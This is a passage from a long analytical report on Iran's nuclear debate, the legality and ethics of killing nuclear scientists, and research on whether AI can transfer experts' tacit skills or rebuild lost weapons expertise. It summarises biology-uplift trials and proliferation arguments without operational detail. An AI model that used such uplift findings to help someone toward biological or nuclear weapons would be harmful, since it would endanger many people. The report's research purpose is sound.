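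In September 2026 a member of parliament, Hossein Ali Haji Deligani, submitted an urgent motion to leave the NPT. According to Veto, an Egyptian news site, he argued that after two rounds of attacks, membership brought Iran nothing but harm. During the argument over the 2020 law, he had defended parliament's right to set nuclear policy, so his campaign began before the wars, though they strengthened his case.

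Another member, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, replied that more senior officials had ruled out withdrawal. He thought Iran should leave only if it already had a nuclear weapon, because even discussing withdrawal could harm the country.

Pressure to leave the treaty grew in November, when the Assembly of Experts, the body of clerics that appoints and oversees the supreme leader, called it an "inevitable necessity" to examine withdrawal and review Iran's defence doctrine. According to Tasnim News Agency's *Revising Iran’s Defense Doctrine Inevitable* (2026), the Assembly cited threats against Iran's nuclear capabilities and the failure of international institutions to protect the country. The reported passages do not mention the dead scientists. Days later, a senior member of parliament called withdrawal a "serious national demand", according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national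 demand' in Iran* (2026).

None of these people can make the decision. Withdrawal would go through the National Security Council, and the supreme leader would have the final say, according to the Associated Press report *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (Naharnet, 2026). The head of the council, Mohsen Rezaei, said in early November that Iran had not decided whether to change its nuclear doctrine. The calls for withdrawal may partly be an attempt to pressure the United States. But some observers also saw parliament's 2020 law as theatre, and the government later carried it out.

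Iran has often cited a religious ruling by Khamenei that forbade nuclear weapons. Israel killed him in February 2026, and on 22 November *Could Iran legalize nuclear bombs?* (Goldberg, 2026) reported that a senior Iranian general had said such rulings could change. It is uncertain how much the ruling ever restrained Iran, since the Amad Plan operated while Khamenei was supreme leader. Even so, his death has probably done more than the death of any scientist to reopen the question of whether Iran should build a bomb.

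## Can killing a nuclear scientist be lawful or justified?

During a war, a state may lawfully kill an enemy scientist who is a member of the armed forces. It may not deliberately kill a civilian scientist unless that scientist is taking a direct part in the hostilities, and lawyers disagree about whether working on a nuclear weapon can count as taking a direct part. Outside a war, killing a scientist is almost always unlawful. Some philosophers think weapons scientists can make themselves morally liable to attack, but their argument holds only if killing the scientists would help prevent great harm.

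Iran's Foreign Ministry says Israel deliberately attacked civilians in June 2025, including scientists and university lecturers. Israel says it attacked only military targets, including people who had lost their protection as civilians. Judging between these claims requires asking whether Israel was entitled to use force in Iran at all, whether the law of war applied at the time, and whether that law allowed Israel to attack each of these people.

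### Killings outside a war

Israel and Iran were not openly at war when the five scientists died between 2010 and 2020. The UN Charter forbids a state to use force in another state's territory, except in self-defence or with Security Council approval. Human rights law also forbids arbitrary killing. It allows police to shoot a gunman who is about to kill someone if they have no other way to stop him, but a scientist whose work might contribute to a bomb in a year or more does not pose that kind of threat. Tobey likewise distinguishes nuclear scientists from terrorists, because the scientists pose no immediate threat of violence and presumably obey their own country's laws.

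The killings cannot count as lawful punishment either, because punishment requires a trial. In *Assassination and Targeted Killing* (2006), the philosopher Michael Gross wrote that killing a named person without due process is "extra-judicial execution and murder". He suggested a review by judges or a trial in the suspect's absence, but the Israeli philosopher Tamar Meisels pointed out that neither would be easy to carry out consistently. Nobody has reported either procedure being used for the Iranian scientists.

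Israel has not admitted to these killings, so it has never published a legal defence of them. It now says it has been at war with Iran for years. If a war was already under way when Fakhrizadeh was killed in November 2020, and he held a high rank in the Revolutionary Guards, he was a lawful target. That argument would not cover Ahmadi Roshan, who appears to have been a civilian employee of an enrichment plant. Even in war, the law forbids killing an enemy by treachery, which includes pretending to be a civilian to get close to him.

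### Israel's claim of self-defence

Israel's foreign ministry defended the operation of June 2025 in a paper that the legal journal JUSTICE (2026) reprinted. The ministry argued mainly that Iran had started an armed conflict with Israel years earlier, through its own attacks and through armed groups it supported. On this view, the operation was a new phase of an existing war, and Israel did not have to justify it as a new use of force. The IDF's *The Legality of Operation Roaring Lion* (2026) makes the same argument about the war that began in February 2026.

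In case others do not accept that a war already existed, the ministry also argues, according to the text in JUSTICE, that Iran had rapidly accelerated every part of its weapons programme, that Israel acted within the "last window of opportunity", and that peaceful means had failed. The ministry denies that this was "preventive self-defence", meaning an attack on a danger that is not yet imminent.

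According to an essay on Just Security, an American website on law and security, the argument from an ongoing conflict is the stronger of the two. But under that argument, a state has to meet the conditions for self-defence only when a conflict begins, so Iran as well as Israel could start large-scale bombing years later without showing any new need for it.

The fallback argument depends on how imminent the threat was. Federica D'Alessandra, a lawyer quoted in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, said the state that uses force has to demonstrate that imminence and provide enough information to support its case. Israel has not published evidence that would let outsiders confirm its claim, and neither US intelligence nor the IAEA had reported an active effort to build a bomb.

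In June 2025, a group of UN human rights experts called the attack "a blatant act of aggression". They said the UN Charter rules out preventive self-defence against alleged nuclear proliferation, and described the scientists' deaths as extrajudicial killings. These experts serve as individuals and do not speak for the UN.

Opinion on the 2026 war has been similarly critical. Global News (2026) reported that the UN's independent fact-finding mission on Iran thought both the American and Israeli attacks and Iran's retaliation violated the Charter. Just Security's *Expert Q&A* also argues that the United States and Israel violated it, but stresses that this does not affect who may be attacked once a war is under way, because the law of armed conflict binds both sides equally, whoever started the fighting. Israel's killing of the scientists could therefore have been unlawful even if its claim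 of self-defence was valid, or lawful even if the claim was not.

### When a civilian becomes a target

An army may attack enemy soldiers at any time, even when they are asleep or unarmed. In *Law and Policy of Targeted Killing* (2010), the legal scholars Gabriella Blum and Philip Heymann explain that this is because soldiers are potentially lethal agents of the hostile side, not because they are guilty of anything. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2026) gives the usual rule for civilians, who lose their immunity from attack only while they are "directly participating in the hostilities".

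The best-known attempt to define direct participation is guidance that the International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC, published in 2009. It sets three conditions:

- The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects.
- It must cause that harm directly, in one causal step, or be an integral part of a specific military operation that does.
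- Its purpose must be to support one side in the conflict by harming the other.

A weapons scientist can easily meet the first and last of these conditions, but direct causation is harder to establish. The ICRC gives scientific research and weapons design as examples of indirect participation, unless they form part of a specific military operation. This holds even when the work is indispensable. An army cannot fight without ammunition, but the workers who make it only build up the army's capacity to do harm, and the experts the ICRC consulted agreed that these workers keep their protection. A looser test would remove protection from large parts of the population.

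According to a footnote in the guidance, the experts generally regarded civilian weapons scientists as protected, but some wondered whether this could hold in extreme situations for people whose expertise was of "very exceptional and potentially decisive value" for the outcome of a war, such as the nuclear weapons experts of the Second World War. The footnote does not make an exception for such people.

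Michael Schmitt, an American military lawyer who attended the meetings, gave more weight to the doubt in his June 2025 article for the Lieber Institute. He wrote that the experts failed to agree on several sensitive issues, so the ICRC issued its own interpretation. Schmitt thinks the test should be how critical a person's work is to the use of force against the enemy. The late Hays Parks, another American military lawyer, argued in 1990 that scientists working directly for the military effort were "far more combatants than civilians". Schmitt leaned towards thinking the Israeli attacks were lawful, based on the public evidence, but said he lacked enough facts to be sure.

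Aaron Dumont and Kai Budelmann, legal researchers at Ruhr University Bochum, argue the opposite in *Beyond the Reactor* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025). They call the American position a minority view and say that deliberately killing these scientists was a war crime. Their reading is closer to the text of the guidance. But the guidance is not a treaty, and Schmitt's account of the meetings suggests that opinion on nuclear experts was less settled than Dumont and Budelmann imply.

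Israel relies on both possible grounds for attack. In JUSTICE, its foreign ministry lists some of the dead as "military scientists" who belonged to the armed forces. It describes the SPND scientists as civilians who took a direct part in hostilities, "all possessing exceptional, necessary expertise", and says they were working to have a pivotal effect on the outcome of the conflict. This wording is very close to that of the ICRC footnote.

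That argument succeeds only if the conflict is the long one that Israel describes. Even the more alarming press reports said Iran was weeks away from a weapon, so no scientist's work on a bomb could have decided the outcome of the twelve-day war of June 2025. Israel therefore needs the claim of a years-long conflict to justify its choice of targets as well as its decision to attack.

### A manager and two professors

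The law is clearest when the head of a weapons programme is a military officer, whom the enemy may attack at any time during a war. A civilian official is different, because working for the defence ministry does not make him a soldier. Israel's foreign ministry seems to accept this, since it classed the SPND scientists as civilians who had lost their protection from attack.

The lawyers writing for Just Security say that a civilian leader becomes a lawful target by ordering specific attacks or commanding forces in the fighting, but not by setting strategy or approving military budgets. By analogy, a civilian who hires staff and pays for weapons research would keep his protection from attack. Even if Jabal Amelian, the head of SPND, was a civilian, his death in February 2026 could still have been lawful as incidental harm, because he died at a meeting with the commander of the Revolutionary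 Guards, who was a lawful target.

A university professor who once worked on weapons has a stronger claim to protection. Tehranchi attended Amad Plan meetings in 2003 and was president of a university when Israel killed him. Civilians lose their protection only "for such time as" they take part in hostilities, so work that ended years ago does not remove it. Even if such a man had secretly gone back to weapons work, the ICRC's reading would still protect him. Schmitt would consider how advanced the programme was, what the man was doing and how important his work was to the programme.

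The purpose of the killings conflicts with the law. Knowledge alone does not make a person a lawful target, but Israel wanted to deprive Iran of knowledge, and a retired expert may have more of it than anyone still working. Israel's reported threats against a much larger group raise the same problem, because a scientist who might join a weapons programme later has not yet done anything that could make him lose his protection.

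A professor with no demonstrated link to weapons is protected under all of these views. Schmitt says research qualifies only if the scientist is doing it in order to produce or use a weapon, and that being useful to a weapons programme is not enough. Sadati-Armaki, who had published on reactor safety and was not on Israel's list, would be protected unless there was evidence of other work. The case against Bakouei Ketrimi, who was on the list, comes mainly from unnamed officials. Israel may have had better secret evidence, but it has published too little for anyone else to apply these tests to each man.

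### Attacks on homes

Deliberately killing a scientist is unlawful if he is a civilian who is not taking part in hostilities, even if nobody else is hurt. If he is a lawful target, the attacker must still take all feasible precautions to reduce the expected harm to civilians around him, and that harm must not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

No formula defines "excessive", and an attack is judged by what the attacker expected rather than by what happened. The two attacks aimed at Seddighi Saber killed at least nine other people. Whether that was excessive depends partly on how far Israel thought his death would set back a bomb, and on how many people it believed were with him. Neither estimate is public. The deaths of relatives are easy to foresee when an air force bombs a home at night, so Israel would also have to explain why it could not have attacked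 the scientists somewhere else. It could reply that the scientists would have gone into hiding after the first strike, as Seddighi Saber did.

On the ICRC's reading, a scientist's location also matters. Bombing a weapons laboratory can be lawful even if it kills a civilian scientist working there, just as bombing a munitions factory can be lawful even if it kills a worker. Dumont and Budelmann accept only such incidental deaths as potentially lawful. Israel attacked most of these men at home, where they had the strongest protection on this reading because an ordinary home is not a military target.

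During the June 2025 war, the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran and the UN's special rapporteur on Iran, Mai Sato, said that the killing of scientists appeared to violate the rule that attackers must distinguish civilians from military targets. They also criticised Israel for a reported lack of effective warnings. Sato had also signed the other UN experts' statement, so the two statements are not fully independent. For its longer *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026), the mission investigated an Israeli strike on Evin prison but none of the attacks on scientists. Iran had refused the mission entry, and Israel had not answered its request for information.

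### The moral argument

An act can be illegal without being wrong, because laws of war have to be simple enough for soldiers to apply and for enemies to accept. Meisels relies on this distinction in *Assassination* (2014), a cautious defence of targeting nuclear scientists. She accepts that the scientists are legally civilians and that the moral arguments against assassination are powerful. But she points out that munitions workers have less than complete protection under moral theories of war, and that under some of these theories, civilians who are responsible for an unjust threat share part of a soldier's status. She concludes that scientists who help to make weapons "may in some cases be morally liable to direct harm".

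An argument of this kind needs five premises:

1. A person who is responsible for an unjust threat to other people's lives can lose his right not to be killed.
2. The weapon he is working on would be such a threat.
3. He knowingly makes an important contribution to it.
4. Killing him would help to prevent the harm, and nothing less harmful would do so.
5. The harm to other people would not be excessive.

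Critics object to treating a scientist as responsible for a threat that will exist only if other people decide to build, keep and use the weapon. A defender of the killing can reply that the scientist is much more closely involved than an ordinary taxpayer, especially if few others could do his work. But the rule against attacking civilians protects people only if governments obey it even when they think an enemy civilian is guilty enough to justify an exception.

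Tobey similarly worries that the world would be more dangerous and less just if every country felt entitled to kill foreigners who advanced their own country's military capabilities. Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, so Iran could use the same argument to justify killing Israeli scientists. Israelis would answer that their weapons deter attack, whereas Iran's leaders have called for Israel's destruction. That is a real difference, but Iran's leaders would say that Israel is the aggressor and Iran is defending itself, and there is no judge whom both sides accept.

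The physicist Qaiumzadeh (2025), in *Academic assassinations are a threat to global science*, asks what would then stop rival powers from killing AI researchers in Silicon Valley or quantum physicists in Beijing. Meisels's argument would not permit killing them merely because their fields are sensitive, but the fear is still reasonable because governments might not respect the limits she sets. Qaiumzadeh also criticizes the UN, UNESCO, the European Research Council and leading national academies for not condemning the killings, although several UN-appointed experts had objected publicly.

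It is also hard to prove that a particular scientist is knowingly working on a weapon. The same calculations can serve a reactor or a bomb, and he wears no uniform and has not been tried. An open letter on openletter.earth (2025) says that the scientists who were killed were doing peaceful work, and argues that nothing could justify killing them because Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the agency had no proof of a systematic effort by Iran to move towards a weapon. That goes too far, since his statement was about Iran's programme as a whole and did not establish what each man was doing. Even so, the burden of proof is on those who want to kill a scientist.

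### What a killing has to achieve

Being liable to defensive killing is different from deserving punishment. A murderer may deserve prison even if locking him up prevents no further crime. Defensive killing is justified only as a way of preventing harm, so if a scientist's death would not make a nuclear attack less likely, his responsibility for the weapon cannot justify killing him.

The scale of the danger from a nuclear attack is a poor argument for killing a scientist unless there is independent evidence that the killing reduces that danger. Supporters of targeted killing can argue that even a small chance of preventing an attack matters a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack would kill 500,000 people. A killing that lowered the chance of an attack by 1 in 10,000 would save 50 lives on average, more than died in any of the attacks on individual scientists. But if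 the killing made Iran's leaders slightly more determined, and so raised the chance by the same amount, it would cause 50 more deaths on average. Nobody can estimate the effect precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

Tobey thinks governments tend to overlook this when they fear for their country's survival. If they regard the harm from doing nothing as infinite, doubts about the intelligence or the consequences can seem irrelevant, and almost any action looks better than none. He was not endorsing this behavior.

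Parts of the legal case also depend on what the killings achieve. An army does not have to show that killing one soldier will help it win. But if a civilian scientist is a lawful target only because his expertise could decide a war, it matters whether someone else could do his work. The Israeli claim that nobody could replace the dead scientists would support that argument, but Israel's own list of about 100 experts weakens the claim. Israel cannot rely on the combined effect of many deaths instead, because lawyers have to assess direct participation person by person.

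A delay can be worthwhile even if the programme eventually recovers, because a government may fall or negotiations may succeed in the meantime. But a killing can make those outcomes less likely. The UN experts noted that the June 2025 strikes came during diplomacy in Muscat, Oman. Tobey had warned years earlier that killings would also give a government a reason to hide its scientists' names and duties from inspectors.

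Tobey concludes that a prudent country would consider assassination only if it had solid evidence of a secret weapons programme, faced a hostile government that threatened its existence and could not be deterred, and had no credible prospect of a diplomatic solution. In June 2025 Iran was clearly hostile, but whether Israel could have deterred a nuclear-armed Iran was a matter of judgement. Israel and US intelligence disagreed about whether Iran was trying to build a bomb, and Israel considered diplomacy exhausted while others were still pursuing it. The killings of 2010 to 2012 are harder to justify by Tobey's standard, because Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, three and a half years after the last killing.

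## Can AI pass on skills that experts never wrote down?

AI can pass on some unwritten skills, and the more it can pass on, the less an employer loses when an expert dies. The evidence is much stronger for conversation and computer work than for manual work. At one large company, an AI tool spread the habits of the best customer-support staff to newcomers, who kept some of the benefit when the tool failed. In the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with AI were no more likely to finish the main set of tasks than novices without it. That trial used models from mid-2025, which often gave wrong advice, and AI has improved greatly since then.

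### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

People leave skills unwritten for different reasons. The British sociologist Harry Collins began studying those reasons in the early 1970s by looking at how laboratories learned to build a new type of laser. No laboratory succeeded from written sources alone, and everyone who built a working copy had been in personal contact with someone who already had one.

Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds:

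- Relational knowledge is what people could say but do not. A cook may keep a trick secret, or may not realise that a beginner needs to hear it.
- Somatic knowledge is what the body learns, such as how to balance on a bicycle.
- Collective knowledge belongs to a community. The rules of a language are an example, and so are the unwritten customs of city traffic.

Most skills combine different kinds of tacit knowledge. A surgeon could explain why she prefers a certain stitch, but her trainee has to practise tying it, and both learn from colleagues when an operation is not worth the risk. Henry applies Collins's scheme to medicine in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, and observes that Collins mainly wants to separate knowledge that people could in principle make fully explicit from knowledge that must remain tacit. An expert's testimony cannot settle which kind a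 skill depends on. When MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees said they could not fully explain their judgement, they may have meant that nobody could, or only that nobody had yet found the words.

Some scholars dispute Collins's scheme. *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge* (2015) questions how Collins defines and names relational tacit knowledge. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, argues that Collins's evidence for collective knowledge shows only that people interact, not that a community knows anything beyond what its members know. If Turner is right, a machine might learn such knowledge from enough examples of people dealing with each other. The three kinds are still useful here because each poses a different obstacle for a language model.

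### What people could say but do not

A language model learns from examples, mostly text, by predicting what comes next. It can therefore pick up a habit that nobody stated as a rule, as long as the habit shows in the records.

In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond tested this idea with 5,172 customer-support workers at a large business-software company. An AI tool followed their written chats with customers and suggested replies, which they could edit or ignore. The company introduced the tool in stages, so the economists could compare workers who had it with those still waiting.

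Workers with the tool resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced workers resolved about 30 per cent more, and those with two months in the job performed as well as colleagues without the tool who had more than six. Weaker workers also began to write more like the strongest ones, which suggests that the tool was spreading good habits and not just saving typing time. The gains were largest for relatively rare problems, which any one worker had little practice in solving.

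During occasional outages, when the tool gave no suggestions, workers still did better than they had before the company introduced it, so they had apparently learned something. The effect was larger for people who had used the tool longer and followed its advice more closely. But those people may have been keener to learn, and a temporary outage cannot show how long a skill would last if the tool disappeared permanently.

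The most skilled workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little. They still increasingly followed the tool's suggestions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that if the best workers contribute fewer answers of their own, later versions of the tool may handle new problems less well. A company could then spread its experts' existing skill widely while producing less new skill for the tool to learn from.

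*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a large randomised experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Customer ratings rose most for the fifth of workers with the lowest initial ratings and fell for the fifth with the highest. The experiment does not show whether people who rely on AI for years build up skill or lose it.

Research in schools is only a rough guide to adult training, but it suggests that how much people learn with AI depends on how they use it. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), from Stanford's AI Hub for Education, reports that the number of studies able to test cause and effect rose from 20 in March 2026 to 52 in November. Education Week reported that students in these studies generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently.

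Unspoken knowledge is unusually easy to capture in customer support. Thousands of people do the same job, and the company keeps their conversations and soon learns whether they solved the customer's problem. But a specialist who is the only person in his organisation doing a job may leave only a few reports, with no colleague's work to compare them with.

### Recording what retiring engineers know

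Civil nuclear power has this problem on a large scale. Many of the people who run American plants joined when most of the plants were being built and are now reaching retirement. Hiring, training and keeping replacements is difficult and slow, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *FY 23 ION-Based Approaches to Address Labor and Knowledge Retention* (2024).

According to Power Magazine, a trade publication, these employers must find out how people actually do the work and then make that knowledge available to newcomers. Several operators have invested heavily in digital versions of their operating procedures. These help mainly with making knowledge available, because a written procedure gives the official method and may omit the adjustments that an experienced operator makes without mentioning them.

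The AI projects have also concentrated on documents. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications*, Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues (2025) looked at how AI could interpret the rules a plant must follow and help draft requests to change its licence. *AI for Interpreting Nuclear Power Plant Documents for Power Uprates*, also from Idaho National Laboratory, used software that finds relevant pages for a language model to work from. The study was meant to establish which tasks such a system could automate and where it made mistakes. Engineers have also used language software to extract maintenance advice from old work orders.

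These tools could save a newcomer from searching thousands of pages, but they mostly recover explicit knowledge that was hard to find. They can recover tacit knowledge only where someone left a trace of it, such as a note on a work order explaining why they ignored the usual method. An employer could fill some of the gaps by interviewing experts before they leave, perhaps with an AI system that keeps asking for reasons. The interviews would still miss anything the experts did not notice themselves doing or did not want to share.

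Little published evidence shows whether successors do better with such tools. A good test would give the tool to some new engineers and not to others, then compare how they handled the rare faults that used to go to the retired expert. No such comparison seems to exist for nuclear plants. Checking the tool's answers to test questions would be a poor substitute, because a newcomer may not know which questions to ask. The customer-support study is still the best evidence that AI can spread experienced people's habits, but people can learn that job in months.

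### What the body learns

A language model can describe a movement or comment on a photograph of the result, but the learner still has to practise. Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much more people achieve with AI than without it. The best evidence on uplift in hands-on work comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It tested whether AI would make risky biology easier for untrained people.

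The trial took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Its 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little or no experience of laboratory work. Researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked on five biology tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. All received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no instruction in the laboratory methods.

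The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The participants with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without AI. That difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance in the full group, but met it among people who attended nearly every session. Participants with AI also mastered this task about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and a larger share of the AI group reached the step in 21 cases. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The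 plausible range was wide, from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

The trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had assumed that about 19 per cent of people without AI and 40 per cent of people with it would finish the core tasks. So few finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI gave no help, but better evidence that mid-2025 models could not quickly turn novices into competent laboratory workers, since 73 of the 77 people with access to them did not complete the core tasks.

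Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show how an experienced person holds a tool or what a healthy sample looks like, which is hard to convey in text. But physical skill may be less of a barrier than it seems. More than half of the people without AI in the trial managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher.

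Many of the novices with AI seem to have failed because their plans were flawed, and not only because they lacked manual skill. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a colleague read participants' conversations with the AI models and their laboratory notebooks. They looked closely at a task that began with planning on a computer and ended with work at the bench. Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials, 56 had seemed to choose correctly, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, and only 12 succeeded.

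On that count, 12 of the 29 people with a sound plan succeeded (41 per cent). The AI models had often given wrong advice at the planning stage, which means that much of the apparent lack of manual skill was a lack of correct explicit knowledge. Practical difficulties still mattered, because the other 17 failed with a plan that could have worked. It is also impossible to know how the people with bad plans would have done with good ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and handled badly worded questions better.

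AI is improving faster than anyone can run such trials. One of the researchers on this trial noted in an article for METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, that four new frontier models came out while it was under way. The researcher called for a new trial about every six months and put the cost of this one at $1.9 million. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work. The best evidence on how much AI helps with hands-on work is therefore more than a year out of date.

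AI helped novices far more when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

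A retired engineer's successor is rarely a novice, but there seems to be no comparable laboratory trial with trained people. They might gain more from AI than novices do because they can spot wrong answers and ask better questions, or they might gain less, as the most skilled customer-support workers did, because they already know much of what it could tell them. According to METR's article, studies of experts are harder to run because experts are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define.

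### What lives in a community

Language is a standard example of collective knowledge, since nobody has written down all the rules that a fluent speaker follows. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, explains that Collins places such knowledge in society as a whole and regards individuals as parasites on it. Language models now write fluently after training on text by millions of people. Machines can therefore acquire some collective knowledge, at least from communities that write a great deal.

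Small communities write much less, and some of what they write never becomes public. Power Magazine reports that Atomic Canyon, which makes AI tools for nuclear power, found that general models had trouble with the industry's terms and abbreviations and made things up. The company was describing a problem its own product was meant to solve, and newer models may do better. But *Practical Application of Large Language Models in the Nuclear Power Generation Industry*, a Dalhousie University thesis, describes a similar difficulty at Canadian plants, which use dense local jargon that is rare in public training data and have scattered, only partly digital records.

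Some laboratory knowledge is also too local or short-lived to publish. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that an AI system planning an experiment has to know which equipment is in use, which samples will keep and which supplies remain. *Beyond the Desk* (2026), a study of scientists who do physical work, describes laboratories and remote field sites as noisy and uncertain places where people must improvise. Much of this information is relational knowledge, which colleagues could tell a machine if they thought to. Sensors and better record-keeping could supply some of the rest.

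Experienced researchers also share a sense of which result to trust and what to try next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested AI systems on 20 such decisions from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. They gave each system the records that existed at the time, asked it to choose the next step, and graded its choice against what the laboratory had decided. The two best systems, from OpenAI and Anthropic, each met about 40 per cent of the grading criteria.

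The AI systems interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed but had failed to apply it. An experienced supervisor gives a student similar help by pointing to the one result that matters. The test was small, with one attempt at each task, and the laboratory's decision may not have been the only good one. Even so, it suggests that a model can know a field's facts and still lack some of the judgement that experts have. A successor who relied on the model would not get that judgement from it unless he already knew enough to give the hint.

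### AI in research in late 2026

By late 2026, AI was very strong in mathematics, programming and theoretical work. It had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and it could complete long programming tasks with little help. Work in these fields can be checked quickly and easily, because a program either runs or fails and software can check a formal proof. An AI system can so make many attempts and discard the bad ones, much as a person learns from practice.

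Progress between models has also been fast. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants, each randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, had eight hours of working time to make a program run faster. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared the models only with each other, so it cannot show how much either improved on work without AI.

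Scientists use AI most for desk work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or changes after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed greater expertise. This suggests that experts still had something to add where a beginner would find it hardest to judge the answer.

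*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence, combining about 15 million interactions with Google's AI systems, data on more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of scientists. The survey covered 637 researchers in the United States and Britain (Gamble, 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*). Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week.

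Codreanu and colleagues found that as AI speeds up analysis and computing, the bottleneck moves to physical experiments and checking results. About 41 per cent of the scientists in the study said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reported that they also spent part of the time they saved checking AI's output. These figures are the scientists' own estimates. Many of the study's researchers work for Google, which sells AI, though Google has no obvious reason to invent a bottleneck that its product does not remove.

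Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, also treats checking AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for science funders. More automated laboratories could ease the shortage of people to run experiments. Eve, an early robot scientist, could already choose which compounds to test and under what conditions. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* argues that a more general system would eventually have to design new instruments and put them to use.

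Such automation would make some manual skills unnecessary without passing them on. Until it is common, a laboratory that uses a lot of AI will have more ideas to test, and its experienced experimenters may become more valuable because they can run the tests and tell when a result is wrong.

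## Could AI rebuild lost expertise in a nuclear weapons programme?

If a weapons programme still has experienced people, AI could probably help them train their successors faster. It is much less likely to restore expertise that has disappeared altogether. The published work on this question consists of arguments, scenarios and expert opinion rather than tests, partly because a realistic public test would spread dangerous knowledge.

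Researchers who expect AI to replace missing experts base their case mainly on how fast AI is improving. Doubters point out that states have often failed to make good use of technology they had obtained. The main studies on both sides date from 2025, so they cover models much weaker than those of late 2026.

### The case for substitution

The European Leadership Network's *The fast and the deadly* (2024), an article for a German foreign ministry conference, makes an early version of the argument. It claims that AI could enable people without the necessary knowledge to make weapons of mass destruction.

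In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, the political scientists Allison and Herzog (2025) argue that language models may soon supply expertise that weapons programmes have always needed skilled people for. They accept that AI expertise is often narrow and that models can be less reliable than human researchers. But progress in AI keeps surprising observers, and Allison and Herzog think that in the worst case the leading systems could rival whole teams of weapons specialists within a few years.

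Allison and Herzog argue that AI could develop skills useful to a nuclear weapons programme even though no company has a commercial reason to build AI for that purpose. They reason that companies earn more from a general model that is good at all of mathematics and science, so these skills could be a by-product of models meant for offices or drug companies. They add that states which had thought a bomb too difficult might come to see it as feasible.

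An AI system that can do original science depends less on having read secret files. Sceptics have argued that language models can only recombine published work and so would be of little use for secret work. Allison and Herzog thought in 2025 that this objection was weakening, and the theorems AI has proved since then support them. However, an engineer still needs an experiment or an experienced colleague to check an untested answer.

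The case that AI could rebuild lost expertise is weakest for tacit knowledge, the kind that killing an expert is most likely to remove. Allison and Herzog expect AI to make the need for this knowledge less of a barrier, but the works they cite are mainly about the knowledge language models contain, not whether people who use them acquire an expert's skill. The 2025 laboratory trial came closer to testing that and found no clear benefit for novices, though it used models that are now out of date.

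Jeffrey Kaplow, a former CIA analyst of nuclear programmes, said in a February 2026 talk that a lack of nuclear engineering knowledge is one of the biggest obstacles for countries that want a bomb, and that AI could in theory fill the gap. The talk was based on a 2025 chapter on AI and nuclear weapons that he wrote with Ryan Musto, and a student newspaper, The Flat Hat, covered it in *AI Club hosts Professor Kaplow for talk on future of nuclear weapons*. His point applies better to a country with few nuclear engineers than to Iran, which is short of people with experience of weapons work.

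### What the scenario figures measure

Allison and Herzog also publish figures that could be mistaken for forecasts of how much AI will help. The figures come from a model that compares two scores as they change over time. P is a state's ability to hide a weapons programme, and combines AI with other technologies such as 3D printing. D is everyone else's ability to detect one. P starts at 20 and D at 50, because most specialists think detection now has the advantage.

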